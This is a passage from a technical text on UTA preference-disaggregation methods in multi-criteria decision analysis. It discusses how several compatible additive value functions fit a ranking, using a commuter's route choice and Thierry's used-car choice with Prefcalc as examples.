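Using a different factor for each criterion, however, can change the ranking. If the analyst doubles only the comfort values in the straight-line function, METRO1 rises from 0.813 to 0.853 while METRO2 stays at 0.813, so the two are no longer tied. Changing the relative weights or the shape of a marginal value function changes the preferences that the additive function represents, and normalisation does not remove these differences.

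### When preferences determine a single function

Measuring length raises a similar problem. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, imagine someone with five rods who can compare them side by side but can lay only a few pairs end to end. Three sets of lengths for rods 1 to 5 fit all the observed comparisons: 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28; 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29; and 14, 15, 19, 21 and 28. Rods 2 and 3 together are as long as rods 1 and 4 together in the first set, longer in the second and shorter in the third. Nobody has compared these two pairs directly, and the other observations don't determine the result.

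The solution for length is to make many identical copies of a standard rod. Laying copies end to end beside another rod measures it to the nearest unit, and a shorter standard gives a finer measurement.

*Additive conjoint measurement* applies the same idea to preferences. Debreu introduced the theory in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964. Krantz and colleagues (1971) and Wakker (1989) give standard treatments of its uniqueness theorem. In the version that Bouyssou and Pirlot state for three or more criteria, the decision maker's preferences cover every combination of levels and meet these conditions:

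- The preferences are complete, transitive and preferentially independent.
- At least three criteria make a difference to the preferences.
- *Restricted solvability*: if an alternative lies between two others that differ on only one criterion, some level of that criterion produces an exact tie with it.
- *The Archimedean condition*: a series of equally valuable steps cannot continue for ever between two levels of a criterion.

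An additive value function then represents the preferences. Any two such functions differ only by a common factor k and constants hᵢ, so exactly one remains after normalisation.

Thierry's interview about cars shows why the theorem holds. Each of his answers marked off an improvement in acceleration worth exactly 1,000 euros to him, so 1,000 euros served as the standard rod. Solvability guarantees that every question has an exact answer, and the Archimedean condition guarantees that a finite number of steps will cover the scale. Repeating the interview with 500 euros, then 250, would locate more points on the curve until only one curve was left. The analyst is free to choose only the starting point on each criterion and the size of the first standard, which correspond to hᵢ and k.

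A handful of ranked alternatives provides no such standard. Five routes contain few differences to compare, and exact matches between them occur only by luck. The commuter's ranking has one exact match, the tie between the metro routes. Comfort also has only four levels, too few to create a match whenever one is needed.

Even a ranking of every possible combination can leave the function undetermined when the scales have few levels. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with levels a, b and c on one criterion and d and e on another. The decision maker ranks all six combinations in the order ad, bd, ae, cd, be, ce. The values a = 3, b = 1, c = 0, d = 3 and e = 0.5 fit this ranking, giving scores of 6, 4, 3.5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. Raising b from 1 to 2 changes the scores to 6, 5, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 0.5 but keeps the same order. No rescaling turns one function into the other, because b's value is a third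 of the way from c to a in the first and two-thirds in the second.

The theorem concerns all of the decision maker's preferences, but UTA uses only the few they have stated. Even if the commuter has definite preferences over all fares and journey times, and a single function represents them, the ranking of five routes is too little information to identify that function.

### How far the commuter's weights can vary

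The polytope's width in a given direction measures how much the value function can vary in that direction and still fit the ranking. For each criterion, one linear program finds the smallest weight that fits the ranking, and another finds the largest. The commuter's problem is small enough to solve by hand.

BUS scores only on price, and the last condition requires its score to be at least 0.05. The weight of price therefore cannot be below 0.05, and the weight of time cannot be above 0.95. A function with w₁₁ = 0.05, w₂₂ = 0.05 and w₂₃ = 0.90 reaches both limits and gives comfort no weight.

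The weight on time can be as low as 0. If w₁₁ = 0.2, w₁₂ = 0.7 and w₃₁ = 0.1, price and comfort account for the whole ranking.

The weight of price is highest when time and comfort together weigh as little as possible. The tie requires comfort to weigh at least w₁₂/7. The first and third conditions require time to weigh at least (0.05 − w₁₂/14) + (0.05 − 2w₁₂/7), counting a negative bracket as 0. As w₁₂ grows from 0, the minimum for time falls faster than the minimum for comfort rises, until the second bracket reaches 0 at w₁₂ = 0.175. Beyond that point, the minimum for comfort rises faster than the minimum for time falls. The combined weight of time and comfort is therefore smallest at w₁₂ = 0.175, where comfort weighs 0.025, time 0.0375 and price 0.9375.

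*Highest comfort weight.* Because the steps sum to 1, w₁₁ equals 1 − w₁₂ − T − C, where T is the weight of time. Putting this into the last condition gives

2C ≤ 0.95 − 2w₁₂/7 − T − w₂₁

The right-hand side is largest when w₂₁ = 0 and 2w₁₂/7 + T is smallest. This sum is again smallest at w₁₂ = 0.175, where its two terms are 0.05 and 0.0375. So 2C is at most 0.8625, and C is at most about 0.431.

| Function | Price | Time | Comfort | Steps that are not 0 |
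|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, highest time | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | w₁₁ = 0.05, w₂₂ = 0.05, w₂₃ = 0.90 |
| Highest price | 0.938 | 0.038 | 0.025 | w₁₁ = 0.7625, w₁₂ = 0.175, w₂₃ = 0.0375, w₃₁ = 0.025 |
| Lowest time | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | w₁₁ = 0.2, w₁₂ = 0.7, w₃₁ = 0.1 |
| Highest comfort | 0.531 | 0.038 | 0.431 | w₁₁ = 0.35625, w₁₂ = 0.175, w₂₃ = 0.0375, w₃₁ = 0.025, w₃₃ = 0.40625 |

The ranking allows a weight from 0.05 to 0.94 for price, from 0 to 0.95 for time and from 0 to 0.43 for comfort. These ranges depend little on the discrimination threshold, δ. If δ were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the upper limits would be 0.999, 0.999 and 0.499.

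The three weights must sum to 1, so they cannot vary independently. The last condition also keeps the weight of comfort at least 0.05 below that of price, so the weight of comfort is always less than 0.5.

Siskos and Grigoroudis (2010), in *New Trends in Aggregation-Disaggregation Approaches*, recommend these paired linear programs because listing every corner of a polytope can take too much computation. They summarise the results in an *average stability index*, which is close to 1 when the programs' solutions agree and lower when they are spread out. The index is a useful warning but a rough measure, because a program may have several optimal solutions and the index depends on which one the software returns. For instance, when the commuter's time weight is at its minimum of 0, comfort can have any weight from 0.1 to 0.3.

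Weight ranges also don't show differences in shape, and two functions with the same weights can rank the same rides differently. The straight-line function has weights of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. A bent function can keep those weights but value the price cut from 30 to 16 at 0.42 and the cut from 16 to 2 at only 0.14. It still fits the ranking if the first two comfort steps are worth 0.01 each and the third 0.04. For two rides with no chance of a seat, the straight-line function scores a 40-minute ride that costs 16 at 0.28 and a 10-minute ride that costs 30 at 0.38. The bent function raises the first score to 0.42 and leaves the second at 0.38, so it ranks the cheaper ride first.

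### Three options the commuter has not ranked

Suppose three new ways of getting to work appear, each with the best level on one criterion and the worst on the other two.

| Option | Price | Time (minutes) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Fast | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Comfortable | 30 | 40 | 3 |

The worst levels are worth 0, so each option's score is simply the weight of the criterion on which it is best. Three compatible functions are enough to produce three different orders:

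| Function | Cheap | Fast | Comfortable | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTASTAR's first solution | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Cheap, Comfortable, Fast |
| Straight lines | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | Cheap, Fast, Comfortable |
| Straight lines, more weight on time | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | Fast, Cheap, Comfortable |

Fast can come first, second or last, depending on which of the three functions we use. All three reproduce the commuter's ranking of the five known routes without error, so the ranking is no reason to trust one order over another.

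The ranking does imply that Cheap is better than Comfortable, although neither dominates the other. Cheap dominates BUS because it costs less and is otherwise the same. The commuter ranked BUS above TAXI, and TAXI dominates Comfortable because it is ten minutes faster. The ranking therefore leaves only three of the six conceivable orders possible, and the table shows all three.

The disagreement remains even when every marginal value function has to be a straight line, which rules out odd shapes like that of the first solution, where a fare of 16 is valued as highly as a fare of 2. Kadziński, Badura and Figueira (2019), in *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, write out the UTA constraints for this case, in which the weights are the only unknowns. For the commuter, the tie between the metro routes fixes the weight of comfort at 3/28 of the weight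 of price. The preference for RER over METRO1 then requires the weight of time to be at least 0.15, and the preference for BUS over TAXI limits it to about 0.62. The six-dimensional polytope shrinks to a line segment. Every function on the segment puts Comfortable last, but some put Cheap first and others put Fast first.

### When the choice of function does not matter

Different functions are a problem only if they lead to different decisions. If the commuter wants to choose among the five original routes, any compatible function will do, since they all give the ranking the commuter entered. The same is true of a choice between Cheap and Comfortable. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example with six combinations, the value of b could be 1 or 2 without changing any option's position, so the difference would matter only if new levels or another criterion were added.

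The answer also depends on the kind of decision. Suppose all eight options are available and the commuter needs only the best one. RER dominates Fast. The commuter ranked RER above METRO2, which dominates Cheap, and above TAXI, which dominates Comfortable. RER is therefore the best option under every compatible function, and the uncertain position of Fast doesn't matter. But if the RER and both metro lines close for repairs, the best option is either Cheap or Fast, depending on which compatible function the analyst uses.

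Value functions that produce the same ranking can still differ in ways that matter for other purposes. An analyst using the weights to describe the commuter's priorities could report a weight of 0.05 or 0.94 for price, and both would fit the five ranked routes equally well.

### What more comparisons add

Each new comparison adds a constraint, so the compatible set either shrinks or stays the same. It stays the same if the comparison already follows from the others. Cheap against Comfortable is one such comparison, so asking the commuter about it would be useful only to check for mistakes.

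Settling comparisons that were still open can narrow the ranges considerably. Suppose the commuter says that Cheap is better than Fast, and later that Fast is better than Comfortable, again with a threshold of 0.05.

| Information | Price | Time | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the five routes | 0.05–0.94 | 0–0.95 | 0–0.43 |
| Also Cheap above Fast | 0.37–0.94 | 0–0.48 | 0–0.43 |
| Also Fast above Comfortable | 0.38–0.92 | 0.06–0.48 | 0–0.28 |

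The first answer halves the range for time but doesn't change the range for comfort. After the second, all compatible functions rank the three new options in the same order, so their ranking is settled even though the weight of price could still be anything from 0.38 to 0.92.

Strict preferences usually cut a piece off the polytope and leave its dimension unchanged. An indifference is more informative because it adds an equation, but people find exact indifferences hard to judge. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) relates uniqueness on finite sets to indifferences that yield linearly independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. The commuter's eight steps have two equations so far, the tie and the normalisation, and would need six more to determine a single point. If the value functions are straight lines, there are only three unknowns, so one more equation is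 enough. For example, if the commuter were also indifferent between Cheap and Fast, the weights would be about 0.475 for price, 0.475 for time and 0.05 for comfort.

Strict preferences can also be enough to determine a single value function in the limit. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, considers a growing series of finite sets of alternatives, each completely ranked. For each set, he takes any additive function that fits the ranking, fixing the zeros and the unit in the same way throughout. If the combined set meets the Archimedean condition and is so finely graded that any difference between two levels can be divided into smaller ones, the functions converge to a single function, whichever compatible function is chosen at each stage.

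Related results hold without assuming that preferences are additive. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves, under regularity conditions, that any preference relation consistent with the observed choices approaches the true one as choices accumulate. In *Preference Identification* (2018), every estimate of the preferences converges, but the numerical value functions that represent them are known to converge only if they are carefully selected. Narens uses the additive form and a fixed normalisation to prove that the value functions themselves converge.

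These theorems describe a limit and do not show how close an analyst will be to it after ten or twenty comparisons. The comparisons must also keep covering new parts of the scales. If the commuter ranked a hundred routes that all cost between 2 and 6, the analyst would still know very little about the value of a fare of 16.

Convergence also requires that the chosen form can represent the preferences. Suppose the value the commuter places on money follows a smooth curve, but the analyst allows only one bend, at a fare of 16. As comparisons accumulate, the set of compatible functions will shrink until a comparison rules out every function that is left. Adding breakpoints may restore the fit, but with the extra unknowns, many functions will probably be compatible again.

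## Completing incomplete preferences by default assumptions

Analysts rarely collect enough comparisons to leave a single value function, but most UTA programs return one anyway and use it to rank every alternative. This takes an *arbitrary completion*: a default assumption, which the decision maker did not supply, fills the gaps in what they said. The case against it rests on four claims:

- The decision maker's statements leave some comparisons open.
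- Several value functions reproduce the statements and disagree about the open comparisons.
- The program returns one of these functions.
- A rule that the decision maker never chose determines which one.

If all four are true, the rule partly determines the ranking of the other alternatives, although the decision maker will probably read that ranking as a description of their own preferences.

### Objections to the four claims

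The commuter has not said whether Cheap is better than Fast, perhaps because nobody asked or because the commuter has no settled view. *Robust Ordinal Regression*, by Greco, Słowiński and colleagues, lists unsettled preferences and a poor grasp of the method among the reasons for incomplete information. A program that puts Cheap first is mistaken if the commuter already prefers Fast. If the commuter has no preference yet, the program can't be mistaken, and its ranking is a suggestion the commuter can accept or reject.

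People seldom dispute that several functions fit the ranked examples, and this does no harm when they all lead to the same decision. The third claim needs qualifying, because UTASTAR averages several solutions instead of stopping at the first. But the average is still one function, and averaging other solutions would have produced a different one.

A decision maker who agreed to use one of these programs, and could have read how it works, has still not made a judgment about fares and journey times. Few people could foresee what a rule about linear programs implies for the options they care about. If the analyst takes the first solution, nobody has chosen a rule, and the result depends on the corner at which the solver happens to stop.

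### Thierry's five cars

An example from Bouyssou and colleagues, in which Thierry chose a used sports car, shows how much a default can matter. He used Prefcalc, a program Jacquet-Lagrèze had presented in 1984. It adds two imaginary alternatives to the user's ranking, one that is best on every criterion and scores 1, and one that is worst on every criterion and scores 0. When several functions fit, Prefcalc picks the one that separates the ranked alternatives most clearly.

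The table lists the five cars Thierry ranked and four others discussed below. Acceleration is the time to cover a kilometre from a standing start, and pick-up is the time to cover a kilometre starting in fifth gear at 40 km/h. The last two columns are average magazine grades on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Car | Thierry's rank | Cost (euros) | Acceleration (s) | Pick-up (s) | Brakes | Road-holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
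| Peugeot 309 16V | 1 | 17,537 | 28.3 | 34.8 | 2.33 | 2.75 |
| Nissan Sunny | 2 | 16,973 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 2.66 | 2.50 |
| Mitsubishi Galant | 3 | 17,219 | 30.2 | 36.9 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Ford Escort | 4 | 19,800 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Renault 21 | 5 | 21,334 | 28.9 | 36.7 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Honda Civic | – | 18,971 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| Peugeot 309 | – | 15,980 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 2.33 | 2.75 |
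| Renault 19 | – | 16,966 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 2.33 | 3.25 |
| Mitsubishi Colt | – | 15,131 | 29.7 | 35.6 | 1.66 | 1.75 |

Fourteen cars form 91 pairs. Dominance settles six of them, Thierry's ranking adds eight, and combining the two adds another four. The Colt, for example, dominates the Galant, which Thierry ranked above the Ford, so the Colt must be better than the Ford. The additive form may settle a few more than these 18, but most of the other 73 were still undecided when Prefcalc ranked all fourteen cars.

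Thierry's ranking of five cars also contains less information than it seems to. It gives four comparisons between neighbours, but the one between the Nissan and the Galant already follows from dominance, so only three are new. Prefcalc had ten unknowns to fix, because it used two straight pieces for each of five criteria.

The high weight on cost, 0.43, comes partly from Thierry's own ranking. The Galant beats the Ford only on cost, so ranking the Galant higher implies that saving about 2,600 euros outweighs the Ford's advantages on the other four criteria.

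Thierry gave only the order of the cars, and Prefcalc chose the distances between them. From the imaginary best car down through his five to the imaginary worst, the gaps in score are 0.16, 0.16, 0.20, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. Six equal gaps that sum to 1 would each be about 0.167, so Prefcalc spaced the cars almost evenly.

### Why brakes counted for almost nothing

The weight of 0.01 for brakes, which Thierry rejected, came from a curve that gave no extra value to any grade above 2.

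The default explains why brakes received no value. Thierry ranked the Nissan just below the Peugeot 16V, although the Nissan has better brakes (2.66 against 2.33). Giving that difference any value would have brought the Nissan closer to the Peugeot, and Prefcalc selected the function that kept the ranked cars apart. Thierry's ranking allowed brakes to have no value but did not require it.

Thierry also thought the ranking put the Renault 19 too high and the Honda too low. The table shows the ranking before and after he set the weights of brakes and road-holding to 0.1 each.

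| Car | Rank before | Score before | Rank after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peugeot 309 16V | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Nissan Sunny | 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Renault 19 | 3 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Peugeot 309 | 4 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Honda Civic | 5 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Fiat Tipo | 6 | 0.54 | 9 | 0.51 |
| Opel Astra | 7 | 0.54 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Mitsubishi Colt | 8 | 0.53 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Mazda 323 | 9 | 0.52 | 8 | 0.53 |
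| Toyota Corolla | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Alfa 33 | 11 | 0.49 | 12 | 0.47 |
| Mitsubishi Galant | 12 | 0.48 | 11 | 0.48 |
| Ford Escort | 13 | 0.32 | 13 | 0.32 |
| Renault 21 | 14 | 0.16 | 14 | 0.16 |

Only seven of the 91 pairs changed order, but they include all three pairs among the cars in third, fourth and fifth place. Both functions reproduce Thierry's ranking of the five cars. The edited function leaves a gap of only 0.10 between the Peugeot 16V and the Nissan, so Prefcalc's rule would not have selected it. Thierry had preferences he had not stated, and the default got some of them wrong.

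His edits also contained a guess, because wanting brakes and road-holding to count equally does not determine how much either should count. He could have raised the weight of brakes to 0.2, the original weight of road-holding, especially since he had at first approved of the road-holding curve.

### Other weights and other reference cars

The edited ranking was no more stable than the first. Bouyssou and colleagues changed its weights from 0.43, 0.23, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.21, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10, in the order of the table's columns. No weight changed by more than 0.02, but the Honda and the cheaper Peugeot 309 swapped third and fourth place. The Honda has the fastest acceleration of the fourteen cars, so it lost the full 0.02 on that criterion. The Peugeot costs 3,000 euros less than the Honda, so it gained more from the extra weight on cost.

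Thierry's statements are consistent with both sets of weights. If the curves keep their shapes, the difference between two scores can change by at most 0.08, the sum of the four weight changes. The smallest gap between his five ranked cars was 0.10, so their order stays the same.

The choice of reference cars had a much larger effect. Bouyssou and colleagues replaced the Peugeot 16V and the Nissan with the Renault 19 and the Mitsubishi Colt, and entered the five cars in the order of the edited ranking that Thierry had approved. Prefcalc now gave weights of 0.53 to cost, 0.06 to acceleration, 0.08 to pick-up, 0.08 to brakes and 0.25 to road-holding. The Renault 19 came first, followed by the Peugeot 309, the Peugeot 16V and the Nissan, and the Honda fell from third to twelfth.

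The two functions disagree about which car is best, but they agree on every comparison that was entered, so the new information does not explain the difference. The new function ranks the Peugeot 16V above the Nissan, then the Galant, the Ford and the Renault 21, so it also reproduces Thierry's original ranking. The edited function likewise reproduces the new ranking.

The set of cars that Prefcalc tried to separate had changed. The Renault 19 is better than the Colt only on brakes and road-holding, so separating them requires weight on those criteria. The Peugeot 16V's main advantage over the Nissan is 0.7 seconds of acceleration, so once neither car was in the reference set, there was less reason to give acceleration much weight.

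In further trials, Bouyssou and colleagues removed the Renault 19 and put back one of the four top cars at a time. The best three usually stayed near the top, the Honda was much less stable, and lower-ranked cars could move a long way. Bouyssou and colleagues were fairly satisfied with this, since people usually care most about the top of a ranking. That is reasonable for someone who wants a shortlist, but it would not have helped a buyer who entered the second set of cars and bought the Renault 19.

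Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, measured this kind of dependence more systematically. They studied UTADIS, a relative of UTA in which the decision maker sorts the examples into ordered categories instead of ranking them. They fitted a function to 20 examples, removed one example, refitted the function, and counted how many other alternatives moved to a different category.

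| Method | University rankings | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear program | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Same, then widening the margins around the category limits | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Same, with a small penalty that favours even steps | 2.7% | 3.2% |

The second method is the closest to Prefcalc's rule. All three methods started from the same examples, so the shortage of examples cannot fully explain the instability. On the simulated data, using a different default removed about three-quarters of the instability. More examples also helped, and with 80 of them the standard program's figures fell below 1%.

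A stable default may still be a bad one, since a program that ignored the examples and always gave every criterion the same weight would be perfectly stable.

### In defence of a default

Bouyssou and colleagues do not conclude that Prefcalc is useless. They argue that when information is incomplete, the analyst has to "complement the available facts by some arbitrary default assumptions". This is true when the decision maker needs a complete ranking or a single choice, but not when a partial answer will do, because a program could report that Cheap is better than Comfortable and leave the position of Fast open. If the commuter then had to choose between Cheap and Fast that morning, they would probably use a hunch instead of a default rule, which other people could at least examine.

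They also question whether a method ought to be stable. If Thierry's preferences were fixed, like the length of a rod, a good method should give nearly the same result whichever cars he ranked. But if the method is meant to make the best use of what he has said so far, its result may reasonably change with what he says. This defence works better for someone still forming preferences than for Thierry, who could already tell that the Honda was too low. It also doesn't apply very well to the experiment with the reference cars, since both sets of examples came from a single ranking he had approved.

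Their third argument is that the examples can be collected to suit the default. A decision maker will naturally pick reference alternatives that seem clearly different, and the analyst can also ask for this. If the decision maker knows that the ranked cars should be far apart in value, the choice of cars gives some information about distances, and the rule that spreads the cars out uses that information.

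This answers part of the criticism. The Renault 19, the Colt and the Galant score 0.61, 0.54 and 0.48 in the edited function, so the second reference set did not follow the instruction, and the Honda fell to twelfth place partly because the examples did not match the default. But Thierry's own choice of examples did not match the default closely either. His edited function put the Nissan 0.10 behind the Peugeot 16V and 0.27 ahead of the Galant, while Prefcalc had set those gaps at 0.16 and 0.20.

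The instruction also removes some of UTA's appeal, because picking examples that are well separated in value requires rough judgments of strength of preference. An analyst willing to ask for such judgments could instead ask the user whether the five cars are about evenly spaced in value, as the default assumes. Thierry might well have replied that the first two were close.

In a later review of the UTA variants, Beuthe and Scannella recommend choosing examples with a *fractional factorial plan*, a small selection of combinations in which the levels of the criteria vary in a balanced way, so that the analyst learns as much as possible from the ranking. Such a plan reduces the number of gaps, whereas picking contrasting examples makes a particular way of filling them more plausible. The two approaches can conflict, because a balanced plan may include alternatives that the decision maker values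 almost equally. It may also require invented alternatives, which are less familiar than cars the decision maker has studied.

### Arbitrary, or left to the user

Greco and colleagues objected more strongly in 2008, writing that the choice of one function or a few from the compatible set is either arbitrary or left to the decision maker. In the second case, the decision maker has to interpret the marginal value functions, which most people find difficult. Greco and colleagues proposed keeping all the compatible functions and working with the comparisons on which these functions agree.

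The choice of a selection rule is arbitrary in the sense that the decision maker's statements don't determine it, since every compatible function satisfies them equally well. An analyst may still have a good reason to prefer one rule, for instance that the function it selects changes little when one example is left out. Such a reason supports the rule in general, but it isn't evidence about whether this buyer cares about brakes.

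Thierry could read the curves, which is evidence against the other half of the criticism. However, he was an engineering student who had studied these fourteen cars closely, and each of the five curves had only two straight pieces. Even he did not rely on the curves alone. He approved of the road-holding curve, then halved its weight after seeing where the Renault 19 ranked. He apparently found it easier to judge the position of a familiar car than the shape of a curve.

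They also complain that most methods process all the statements together, so the decision maker can't tell which statement produced which part of the result. For example, Thierry saw that the weight for brakes was wrong, but nothing on the screen connected it to his placing the Peugeot just above the Nissan. If he had known, he could have told the program that the Nissan was close behind instead of redrawing two curves by hand.

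### What a user's approval is worth

Thierry found the edited ranking fully satisfactory. He counted it in Prefcalc's favour that he would have bought the same car with its help, and said he now understood his priorities better. Bouyssou and colleagues treat this as a common psychological pattern. People trust a tool more after it confirms what they already believed, even if they have only a vague idea of how it works. They are then readier to use it in situations they know less well, where they are least able to notice a mistake.

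Thierry's approval does carry some weight. Before he knew of any formal method, he had narrowed the fourteen cars to four: the Peugeot 16V, the Nissan, the Honda and the Peugeot 309. These are the top four in the edited ranking, whereas Prefcalc's first ranking had the Renault 19 in its top four. He had also dropped the Peugeot 309 before the Honda, which agrees with the edited order. Someone with views this definite would probably have rejected the function that put the Renault 19 first and the Honda twelfth.

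But the edited ranking did not predict Thierry's views of the Renault and the Honda. He changed the curves after complaining about both cars, so they could be expected to move in the direction he wanted. The first ranking was a fairer test because he had told the program nothing about either car, and that ranking got both wrong.

An analyst can set up such a test by asking the decision maker to compare a few more alternatives before seeing the program's ranking. If the function ranks these correctly, that is better evidence than approval afterwards, when people may adjust their opinions to the result. Decision makers who have no opinions yet are entitled to decide by approving the ranking, but their approval cannot confirm that the ranking reflects a preference they already held.

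Approval of a curve can also depend partly on luck. Thierry liked the cost curve because it was nearly flat up to about 17,600 euros, close to his budget of around 17,500. Prefcalc built the curve from two pieces of equal length, so it could bend only at the middle of the fourteen cars' price range, which happened to be about 17,600. If his budget had been 15,500 euros, the program could not have put the bend there, whatever he had said about the five cars.

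## The shape of the marginal value functions as an assumption

Thierry's cost curve could bend at only one price because Prefcalc had fixed the permitted shapes before he ranked any cars. Every version of UTA requires a choice of which curves to consider. Before any rule selects a function, that choice settles some of what the decision maker left unspecified.

For instance, the commuter's ranking left the order of Fast and Comfortable open with the original breakpoints, but if the marginal value functions are straight lines, Fast always ranks above Comfortable. That order comes from the assumed shape of the functions, since the commuter gave no new information.

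New methods still use UTA's straight pieces, including the one in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026).

### One straight line per criterion

The commuter ranks the metro routes as tied, which sets an exchange rate between comfort and money at fares of 2 and 4. If the marginal value functions are linear, the same rate applies at fares of 28 and 30, so one judgment covers the whole scale and a short ranking can settle many comparisons. This assumes that saving two units matters as much to the commuter on an expensive ride as on a cheap one.

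If that belief is false, a consistent ranking can look contradictory. Greco and colleagues invented a firm that wants to hire a sales manager and scores fifteen candidates from 0 to 100 on three criteria. Kadziński and colleagues reused the data and supposed that the chief executive ranked five candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Sales experience | International experience | Human qualities | Executive's rank | Score with bent curves |
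|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Fourny | 25 | 30 | 12 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Varlot | 62 | 43 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Fleichman | 7 | 55 | 12 | 4 | 0.2 |

No straight-line function fits this ranking. The tie between Ferret and Frechet makes 26 points of sales experience worth 63 points of human qualities. At that rate, Varlot's 37-point lead over Fourny in sales experience is worth about 90 points of human qualities. Fourny leads by only 12 points in human qualities and is also behind on international experience, so Varlot would score higher, which contradicts the ranking.

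The last column comes from curves that fit without error. Sales experience is worth nothing up to 9 and 0.3 from 25 upwards. International experience is worth nothing up to 55 and 0.2 at 62. Human qualities are worth 0.2 at scores of 12 and 25, and 0.5 from 88. These curves could well match the views of an executive who thinks that some sales experience is essential but more adds little, and who wants nobody with a zero for human qualities.

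Kadziński and colleagues keep the straight lines and suppose that the executive drops Varlot from the ranking. The remaining statements are then consistent, but every compatible straight-line function puts Varlot ahead of all fourteen other candidates, including three that the executive had placed above Varlot. An analyst who finds a contradiction should therefore try more flexible curves before asking anyone to withdraw a statement.

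### Dividing the scale into equal pieces

With more pieces, the exchange rate can change along the scale, but only at the breakpoints. The table illustrates this with the commuter's journey times, which run from 40 minutes to 10, and sets the weight of time to 1 for simplicity.

| Equal pieces | Inner breakpoints (minutes) | Value of 30 minutes | Value of 20 minutes | Value of the cut from 30 to 20 |
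|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 25 | 0–0.67 | 0.33–1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 30, 20 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 4 | 32.5, 25, 17.5 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.67 |

With two pieces, the values of 30 and 20 minutes can vary widely, but the cut from 30 to 20 is always worth exactly a third of the weight. Each piece covers 15 minutes and the cut spans 5 minutes of each, so it adds a third of each piece's value. A commuter who has to arrive within 20 minutes to take a child to school might care about little besides this cut, but a two-piece function can't represent that preference, whatever ranking the commuter gives.

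Moving from three pieces to four makes the cut less flexible, because the breakpoints at 30 and 20 disappear. A finer division is guaranteed to keep every compatible function only if it keeps the old breakpoints, as it does when an analyst goes from two pieces to four or from three to six. For the same reason, four straight pieces can fit better than five. Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues (2016) found this with one simulated ranking in *UTA-poly and UTA-splines*.

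Enough pieces can approximate any curve, but *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) recommends a limited number for practical decisions. If an analyst averages over the compatible functions, a criterion with more pieces also tends to get more weight.

### Any non-decreasing function

Greco and colleagues object that any number of breakpoints is arbitrary and restrictive. Their method, UTA-GMS, accepts every curve that never falls as performance improves. It needs only finitely many unknowns, because the ranking constrains a curve only at levels that some reference alternative has. None of the commuter's routes costs 16, so no constraint involves the value of a fare of 16.

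The unknowns are then the steps between the levels that occur, with four steps for the fares of 30, 6, 4, 3 and 2, three for time and three for comfort. Each score is a sum of these steps, without interpolation, so the problem is still a linear program. The analyst loses nothing by ignoring the levels in between, because a non-decreasing curve can pass through any non-decreasing sequence of values. When a new alternative arrives, the analyst adds its levels as further unknowns. A new ride at 16 would be worth at least as much as one at 30 and at most as much as one at 6, other things being equal.

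With two pieces for price, the tie between the metro routes made a great chance of a seat worth exactly a seventh of the price cut from 16 to 2. With general functions, it has to equal only the value of the cut from 4 to 2, which the commuter actually faced. The range of compatible values grows accordingly, with the same ranking and a threshold of 0.05 throughout:

| Permitted curves | Unknowns | Value of a great chance of a seat | Weight of comfort |
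|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 3 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Two pieces for price, three for time and comfort | 8 | 0–0.13 | 0–0.43 |
| Any non-decreasing curves | 10 | 0–0.32 | 0–0.45 |

General functions require a decision maker to believe only that preferences are additive and that a better level is never worth less. These assumptions are so weak that they settle few new comparisons. *Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements* (Spliet and Tervonen, 2014) works out when one comparison implies another under these assumptions, and concludes that general functions are unlikely to be useful on their own when the decision maker only compares whole alternatives. For example, with general functions, the commuter's tie gives no information about the difference in value between fares of 28 and 30.

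An analyst who needs firmer conclusions can ask the decision maker about the shape of the curves. Siskos describes a variant called UTA II that first builds the curves with separate techniques, such as trade-off questions, and then uses the ranking only to find the weights. This requires the longer interview that UTA was meant to avoid.

### Smooth curves

Sobrie and colleagues object to straight pieces for a different reason. Economists usually assume that trade-offs change gradually, and they interpret the slope and curvature of a value function as describing a person's preferences. A sudden bend at a point the analyst picked is hard to explain to that person, even if the function fits every example.

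They also show that marginal value functions with too few pieces can fail to reproduce a ranking. In their example, alternatives with scores of (100, 0) and (0, 100) on two criteria tie for first place, (25, 75) comes next and (75, 25) is last. Straight lines give all four an overall value of 0.5, while curves of degree 3 give 0.5, 0.5, 0.46 and 0.33. Two equal pieces would also fail, because the last two alternatives would tie whatever values the functions took at the midpoint. Three equal pieces would be enough, so the example supports flexibility more than smoothness.

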